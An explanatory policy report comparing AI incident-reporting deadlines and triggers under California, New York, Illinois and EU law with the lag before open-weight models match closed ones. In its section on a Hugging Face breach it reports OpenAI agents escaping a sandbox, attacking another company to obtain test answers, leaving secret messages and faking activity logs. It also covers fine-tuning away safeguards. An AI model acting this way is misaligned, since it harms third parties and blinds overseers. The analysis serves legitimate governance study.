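# AI incident reporting deadlines and the time before open-weight models catch up

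## Why compare reporting deadlines with the spread of open-weight models?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused serious harm or, under some laws, has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. Three recent laws require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act. The deadlines are short. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) gives California's as 15 days, or 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

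Over the same few years, several companies have published models that anyone can download, and the best of these have matched the leading commercial systems months later. A dangerous event at one company may therefore be an early sign of what people elsewhere will soon be able to do without that company's permission or knowledge. Whether a report comes early enough to help depends on how long open models take to catch up and on what else has to be done before they do.

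### Closed and open-weight models

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service, either in an app or through an interface that other software can call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 as examples. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, puts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the data and code used to train them.

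Publishing weights has advantages. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and open weights let researchers without that money study the internals of a capable system. Users can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that security teams can also adapt open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers.

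A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete copies on private machines or those uploaded elsewhere.

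Most of the protections around a model are also lost when its weights are released. A closed developer can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and repair a weakness for all users at once, because it controls access to the model. The training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests remains after release, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge have not held up well either. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke state-of-the-art methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data works better, at least for some biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where dangerous and defensive skills overlap so much.

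The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They also describe how this barrier can fail when one competent team strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result, which people with far less skill can then download.

While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, the developer can respond to a report by altering the model or cutting off the user. Once an open-weight model has the capability, potential victims and the people who protect them must respond instead, by patching software, screening orders for risky materials or planning for recovery. The last chance to address the danger in an open-weight model itself comes just before its developer releases the weights. Z.AI made some use of that chance with GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners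 examined before the release.

### What an incident report is for

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing generative AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which makes the fullest official argument for reporting in the American debate. Its chapter on what it calls adverse event reporting argues that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so a government needs some way to find out what goes wrong after release. American authorities already collect reports of aircraft incidents, reactions after vaccination and attacks on computer networks.

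One purpose of incident reporting is to help regulators learn about hazards they did not predict. A collection of reports can also expose a weakness that many products share. Developers hold most of the evidence needed for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that they have the logs and documentation but poor incentives to share some of what they find, so outsiders may never learn the causes of an incident unless a law compels disclosure.

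Reports also help people coordinate a response. Bommasani and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of reporting is getting information to the relevant actors quickly. They want reports to reach agencies with authority and expertise in the affected field, which may be able to act under their existing powers.

The third purpose, warning others, matters most for a comparison with open-weight models. The California report suggests that agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers who might benefit. Other developers would probably benefit because a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards) often works on several companies' models, so one firm's incident can reveal a weakness in another firm's product.

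This case rests largely on analogy with other industries' reporting systems, since there was no mature one for AI to draw on. Those systems also give reasons for caution. Compliance has been low in some mandatory schemes, including the one for vaccine reactions, and administering mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms so that useful reports aren't lost among trivial ones. That is sensible for learning from incidents, but a report made only after harm occurs cannot warn of that harm in advance.

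California's legislators intended SB 53 to provide warning of AI risks. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and refer to timely information for the government. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It adopts key elements of the expert report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

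Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on what incident reports should do. Some want enough detail to establish causes, while others would accept a signal that something deserves investigation. The choice affects how soon a useful report can be ready, since a developer may know within a day that an intruder has misused its model but need weeks to work out how. The European Commission's reporting template handles this in stages. The early report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. A short deadline therefore produces an alert that may lack the technical details a defender would want.

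### The lag as time to prepare

If capable models will spread anyway, one response is to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urges governments to reduce the damage that a given capability would do at a given level of diffusion.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner turned this into an argument about time. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner objected that although training the world's best model costs more each year, the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that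 needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Controls aimed at the most advanced systems can concentrate on a few large computing sites, but controls aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more and more people and machines as that ability becomes cheaper to build. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and every large landowner was a suspect.

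She concludes that the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones is best treated as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She defines the buffer as starting when a clear forecast of the capability exists, which may be before any company releases it, and ending when the capability is widely available. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and a modest delay in open releases makes it end later. She suggests using the time for measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

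In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability and describes the gap as a "preparation time" for defenders. That phrase could equally mean the time defenders have or the time they need, and the comparison with reporting deadlines depends on distinguishing the two. From here on, "open-weight lag" means the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well on a stated measure, and "preparation time" means the time defenders need to act on a warning.

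AISI limits the window to defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". A security team with access to the new model can use it to look for flaws in its own software before attackers do. A small water company that lacks access, or has nobody to use the model, depends on others to warn it of coming threats.

Some writers doubt that the window is worth much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter article, discusses a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. "Mythos" refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that had found hundreds of vulnerabilities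 in the Firefox browser. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, similarly asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily.

This is a good argument against relying on restriction for ever, an approach Toner also rejects. It defeats the idea of a buffer only if the lag is too short for anything useful to happen in it. Toner concedes that this may be so, because the buffer could be very brief, the necessary changes could be very hard, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found little concrete evidence on how well most preparatory measures work against AI-related harm, although some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature in their own field.

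### From a new capability to its free availability

An incident report is one step in a longer chain of events. A company releases a closed model with a dangerous new capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Some time later, a user turns the model against a real target, or the model itself acts outside its developer's control. The developer has to discover the incident before it can report it to the authority. Automated monitoring does not catch everything, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If the law allows it and the authority decides to, it then warns those who can use the information, and they start to patch, screen or plan. Meanwhile, other developers are training open-weight models, one of which eventually matches the closed model's capability.

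The time to spare at the end of this chain is a subtraction:

time to spare = open-weight lag − (time from release to incident + discovery delay + time to report + time to pass the warning on + preparation time)

Here the discovery delay is the time between the incident and the developer learning of it. A positive result means defenders finish before the open-weight model arrives. The lag starts when the closed model is released, but a reporting deadline cannot start until there is an incident to report, so part of the lag has already passed before the law has any effect.

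Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that open-weight models take 180 days to catch up with a developer's model, and an incident happens on day 60. The developer notices it 30 days later and reports it after another 15, and the authority takes 15 more to issue a warning. Defenders get the warning on day 120, 60 days before open-weight models catch up. If the developer took 80 days to notice the incident instead of 30, defenders would have 10 days. Cutting the time to report from 15 days to one would give them 14 more days in either case.

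Events may not follow this order. An incident during internal testing, before the closed model is on sale, would give defenders extra time, while an open-weight model could catch up before any reportable incident happens. Defenders also have other sources, including developers' announcements and published tests such as AISI's, so a mandatory report adds warning time only if it contains something they haven't already learned from those sources.

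A developer can meet its reporting deadline while defenders still get the warning too late to use it, because the deadline limits only one of the steps between an incident and the warning. This can happen even though the laws set deadlines in days and open-weight models take months to catch up, which makes a report filed on the last permitted day look early.

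## How soon must an incident be reported, and from what moment?

Summaries of the laws often give the length of a reporting window but not when it starts. The windows described here start when the developer comes to know or believe something about the incident, not when the incident happens. Two developers that have identical incidents on the same day can therefore have deadlines weeks apart.

### California: 15 days from discovery

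SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The rule is in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Critical safety incidents are the events that the state laws make reportable, and most kinds count only if someone has already been harmed.

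The report to Cal OES must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Someone who knew these things could write the report in an hour. Most of the 15 days is presumably there because a developer may have to investigate whether an event meets the legal definition.

The section does not define "discovering", which could refer to several moments. An engineer may see an alert that later turns out to concern a critical safety incident. Investigators may then take weeks to establish what happened, and the company's lawyers may need longer still to conclude that the event meets the statutory test. A cautious developer would count from when the incident was reasonably clear. A developer could still argue for counting from the lawyers' conclusion, because it must discover "the critical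 safety incident", and an alert is only a sign of one. The section also does not specify whose knowledge counts, and a night-shift engineer may learn of an event a week before the general counsel does.

A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report. This makes it safer to file early with an incomplete account, but the amendment is optional and has no deadline, so a few lines filed on day 15 could be all that Cal OES ever receives about an incident. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies a related weakness in the state laws, which require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

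A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. If an AI agent were still interfering with a hospital's equipment, for example, the developer would have to alert people who could act on the spot. The ordinary report to Cal OES still seems to be due within 15 days, but the drafting leaves some doubt because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one. The 24-hour rule also ends with the phrase "as required by law", which might mean only that the developer should choose the legally correct authority, or might limit the duty to disclosures that another law already requires.

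This rule also depends on what the developer "discovers". Under a literal reading, a company could suspect imminent danger for days before its 24 hours began, though few companies would want to defend that reading after a death.

### New York and Illinois: 72 hours from a reasonable belief

New York's RAISE Act gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The deadline is in section 1422 of the General Business Law, published on the New York State Senate's *Reporting* page. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating further amendments with legislators, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

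Those 72 hours start either with "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the two can be. On 8 February 2027 a frontier developer loses control of an AI agent during an internal project, and the agent sends commands to machinery at a bottling plant. A machine starts unexpectedly and injures two workers. The project ends that day and the agent stops running, so nobody is in further danger. The plant's owner contacts the developer on 1 March, and by that evening the developer has found in its own logs that commands went out seconds before the accident. This is surely enough for a reasonable belief that a loss of control has injured someone, which would be a critical safety incident. But the machine was old, and the developer wants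 to rule out a mechanical fault. On 29 March its engineers conclude that the agent was responsible.

The developer must report to New York by 4 March if the deadline runs from its reasonable belief, or by 1 April, four weeks later, if it runs from the determination. In California the deadline would be 16 March if the developer discovered the incident when it read the logs, and 13 April if it discovered the incident when the engineers finished. These deadlines fall between 24 and 64 days after the accident, including the 21 days before the developer knew anything about the incident.

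New York's law joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which one prevails. Counting from the earlier one is the more sensible reading, since a developer could otherwise make the reasonable-belief test pointless by delaying its determination. A company under pressure might still argue for counting from the later one.

An outsider can more easily check when a developer had reason to believe an incident had occurred than when it discovered one. An investigator can look at the logs and messages the developer had on a given day and ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. The developer's own view of whether it had finished investigating matters much less. But the test still depends on facts the developer has learned, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have no deadline to meet.

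New York's 24-hour rule copies California's almost word for word, including the word "discovers". The less urgent 72-hour duty therefore has the stricter starting point, since it begins once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If that developer only suspects that more people are about to be hurt, the 72-hour deadline clearly applies, but it is open to dispute whether the 24-hour period has also begun.

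The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new state office, which, according to Mondaq, is part of the Department of Financial Services. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes an online portal that the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must register there. The duty to report incidents also covers frontier developers with lower revenue.

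Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Section 15 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* drops the reference to a determination. The developer has 72 hours from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the only possible deadline in the bottling-plant case would be 4 March. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule as the other two states and also uses the word "discovers".

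Illinois requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties for not reporting apply only to large frontier developers. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. A small company that had trained a very large model would have to report but would not face these penalties.

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois duty begins. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its obligations following in 2028. A client alert on the same site, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, lists incident reporting among the obligations that start on 1 January 2028. The enacted text supports the earlier date, because it expressly delays the safety frameworks and independent audits until 2028 but not incident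 reports.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, groups the three state laws together because all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The laws' reporting sections share whole sentences. The differences that matter for timing are the deadline, which shortens from 15 days to 72 hours, and the moment the clock starts, which moves from discovery of an incident to reasonable belief that one has occurred.

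Starting the clock earlier may gain more time than shortening the deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes the report due 12 days sooner, which is between 6% and 10% of the lag that the UK AI Security Institute estimates for open-weight models in hacking ability. In the bottling-plant case, counting from the reasonable belief instead of the determination gained 28 days.

All three states also allow a federal rule to replace their own deadlines. A developer could comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated, provided the standard is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. New York would still require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports at the same time as the originals. No federal statute yet sets such a standard. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that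 include incident reporting, but none had become law by late November 2026.

### The European Union's two separate duties

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents", and people often confuse them. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

A model here is a trained network that can serve many purposes. A system is a finished product for a particular use, and it may contain a model that another company trained. If a firm sells software for ranking job applicants that runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the firm provides a high-risk system and the model's developer provides a general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

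Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks whether products comply with the rules) in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

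These deadlines will have little practical effect for some time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's 2026 "omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 may still formally stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will cover almost no systems until the rules that classify them as high-risk apply.

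Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the relevant provision for a comparison with open-weight models because it covers the companies with the most capable closed models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect it. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. Providers report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

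The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign and follow in order to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part. Its Commitment 9 sets four limits for the first report, according to what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
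- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

Three of these numbers also appear in Article 73, which probably explains much of the confusion, but the five-day limit does not. Anyone who looks up the "EU deadline" for a hacking incident and stops at Article 73 will miss the limit most likely to apply to a frontier developer.

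Article 73 counts from awareness of the incident, while the Code counts from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be much later. If a developer read in the news about an attack on a shipping company and learned a month afterwards that the attackers had used its model, its five days would begin when it learned of that use. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to trigger the duty, without proof that the model caused the harm. In the bottling-plant case, the developer would have become aware from its logs on 1 March, and if it had signed the Code, its first report would be due by 6 March. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define the term.

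Signatories also agree to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain nothing comparable. The signatories' commitments could shorten the discovery delay, which the American deadlines do not limit, although the Code does not specify how quickly a signatory must discover an incident.

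The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report, with a full analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm as far as possible and has assessed and reduced the related risks.

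Suppose the developer in the bottling-plant case does all this by 30 April. After its first report on 6 March, it owes an update by 3 April and a final report by 29 June. The final deadline is 120 days after it read the logs, or roughly four months, which is the lower end of the UK institute's estimate of the lag. The authorities would have known of the incident since early March, but they might not get a full explanation of how the model got past its safeguards until the end of June. Some of that explanation could come sooner, because the developer must include details in its updates as they become available.

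Following the Code is voluntary. A provider that has not signed it still has to report without undue delay, but would have to argue with the AI Office about what that means for a particular incident. The Code also allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments. Its drafters assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have these obligations. They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

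One event can trigger both European reporting duties. If a hospital's diagnostic software relied on a general-purpose model and contributed to a patient's death, the software company would report to its national authority under Article 73 once the high-risk rules applied. The model's developer would separately report to the AI Office under Article 55. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have 10 days from learning of its model's part in the death. The two companies could learn of the death on different days, and each would have to report even if the other already had.

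| Law | Who must report | To whom | Window | What starts the window | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, section 22757.13 | Frontier developers | Cal OES; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "Discovering" the incident; for the 24 hours, discovering the imminent risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, section 1422 | Frontier developers | New state office; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief; for the 24 hours, discovering the imminent risk | 1 January 2027 |
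| Illinois SB 315, section 15 | Frontier developers | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Facts that support a reasonable belief; for the 24 hours, discovering the imminent risk | 1 January 2027 on the likelier reading; one client alert gives 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the incident | In practice with the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
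| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers of such models that have signed the Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in the incident | Voluntary |

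## Which events must be reported, and is a new dangerous capability one of them?

The reporting deadlines apply only to events that fit a legal definition, and nearly all of these require that harm has already happened. A developer that finds a dangerous new capability in its own model has no incident to report under any of these laws, but it may still have to disclose the capability in other ways, on a schedule tied to the model's development and release.

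### Critical safety incidents in the American states

As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The definition in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
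- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or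 theft if a person did it.

Suppose someone uses a model's help to make a chemical weapon, which kills 12 people and seriously injures another 20. With 32 casualties, the attack seems to fall short of the threshold of more than 50, even though the same weapon might have killed hundreds in a busier place. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. Arnold and Llerena also treat that number as a measure of actual harm. California's Attorney General could still argue that a risk of mass death had partly materialised.

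The condition about human oversight matters more for a comparison with open-weight models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, notes that a cyberattack does not count if a human directs the model to carry it out, however much damage it does. If criminals used a closed model to shut down a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, the attack could fall outside the definition because of their own part in it. The Act gives no test for whether choosing the target and then leaving the model to work alone for a week amounts to "meaningful" oversight. Yet much of the worry about open-weight models is about what criminals will do with them, and a successful attack with a closed model would be some of the best evidence of that.

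SB 53 does not count a risk if it comes from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than a foundation model (the law's term for a large general-purpose model). Open-weight models of that kind are also foundation models, so a closed developer can't use this exclusion merely because one of them already gives out the same information.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

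The EU AI Act requires much less harm. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

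One death is enough, so the chemical attack that killed 12 people would qualify if it happened in Europe. The attack on the payment network probably would too, because the definition has no exception for harm that a person directed.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, goes further than the Act by making cyberattacks and thefts of model weights reportable. The drafters plainly meant signatories to report these events even when nobody is hurt, since they set a separate five-day limit for reporting them. They also instructed readers to interpret the Code's terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company reluctant to report a break-in that hurt nobody could still cite the Code's glossary, under which the Act's definitions override any competing interpretation.

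It is also unclear whether developers must report incidents that occur during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a developer might argue that an unreleased model is exempt. Recital 115, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), suggests otherwise, because it refers to serious incidents that arise from a model's development as well as its use. Signatories of the Code also agree to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

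The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report a near miss as an incident. But if it undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable, they must update that model's risk report, which goes to the AI Office. The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time".

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face tested the American definition. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

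On 10 August an Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local.

Most of the definition clearly does not apply. The breach caused no physical injury, so it could not count as a theft of weights or a loss of control, even if OpenAI had little control over its agents at the time. The agents' conduct is closer to the Act's description of a catastrophe, since they attacked another company without human instructions and evaded their developer's restrictions. But the Act requires more than $1 billion in damage, and the financial damage was limited. A fall in either company's share value would not have counted towards that total.

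The remaining provision, on deception, is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. The breach had to meet all three of its conditions.

One requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable but uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, after the hearing, when METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks very much like deception aimed at its monitoring.

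The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, and the wording of the Act supports them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the Act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

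Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and the limited damage at Hugging Face fell far short of mass casualties.

There is a reasonable case on the other side. The condition requires a greater risk of catastrophe, but not actual harm. The agents had just attacked computers without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which the Act lists as routes to catastrophe. Much depends on the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which the Act doesn't specify. A developer could compare the new model with its previous one or with its last risk assessment, and choose whichever shows the smaller increase.

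Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew on 10 August. It looks weaker after METR's findings about the logs, though reporting might still not be required if the condition on catastrophic risk isn't met. The 15-day window opens on discovery, so a developer that first learned of faked logs weeks after an attack would have to reconsider whether it must report.

Cal OES defended its position by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, and it fits Bommasani and colleagues' advice to start with a narrow set of harms, since many ordinary break-ins at an AI company reveal nothing about its models.

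The defence is less persuasive for this breach, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack nobody had ordered. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must work out whether its model deceived it, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to reveal these facts. They add that a law that covers only disasters gives a government little information it would not get anyway. The required report is only a few lines long, so a lower threshold would add little work for developers.

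Anyone can submit a report through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so Hugging Face itself could have reported the attack. But the same definition would have applied, and Cal OES has no duty to review reports from the public.

Other incidents have fallen outside the law. Mission Local lists cases in which AI systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The definition is so narrow that Cal OES could receive no reports even if every developer complied.

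The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, would probably have required a first report within five days, whether or not the agents had deceived anyone. A signatory whose agents broke into another company would have carried out a cyberattack, which is on the Code's list of reportable events.

### Stolen model weights

A theft of weights could end the open-weight lag at once. If a thief posted a closed model's weights online, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model that day. An unreleased model might become freely available before the developer's own customers could use it. A thief working for a foreign government would probably keep the weights secret, so only one more organisation would gain the capability.

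SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a thief takes a closed model's weights on 1 March and posts them online on 8 March. On 1 July a criminal uses the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Even if the developer links the death to the theft that same day, its report to Cal OES is not due until 16 July, 137 days after the theft. The developer may never make that link, because the criminal is running the model on a private machine and the developer has no record of its use.

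The other provisions do not help much. A person stealing a model worth more than $1 billion would not by itself meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe, because the definition depends on something the model itself does. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might meet the provision on deception if it misled its developer while doing so and the escape showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

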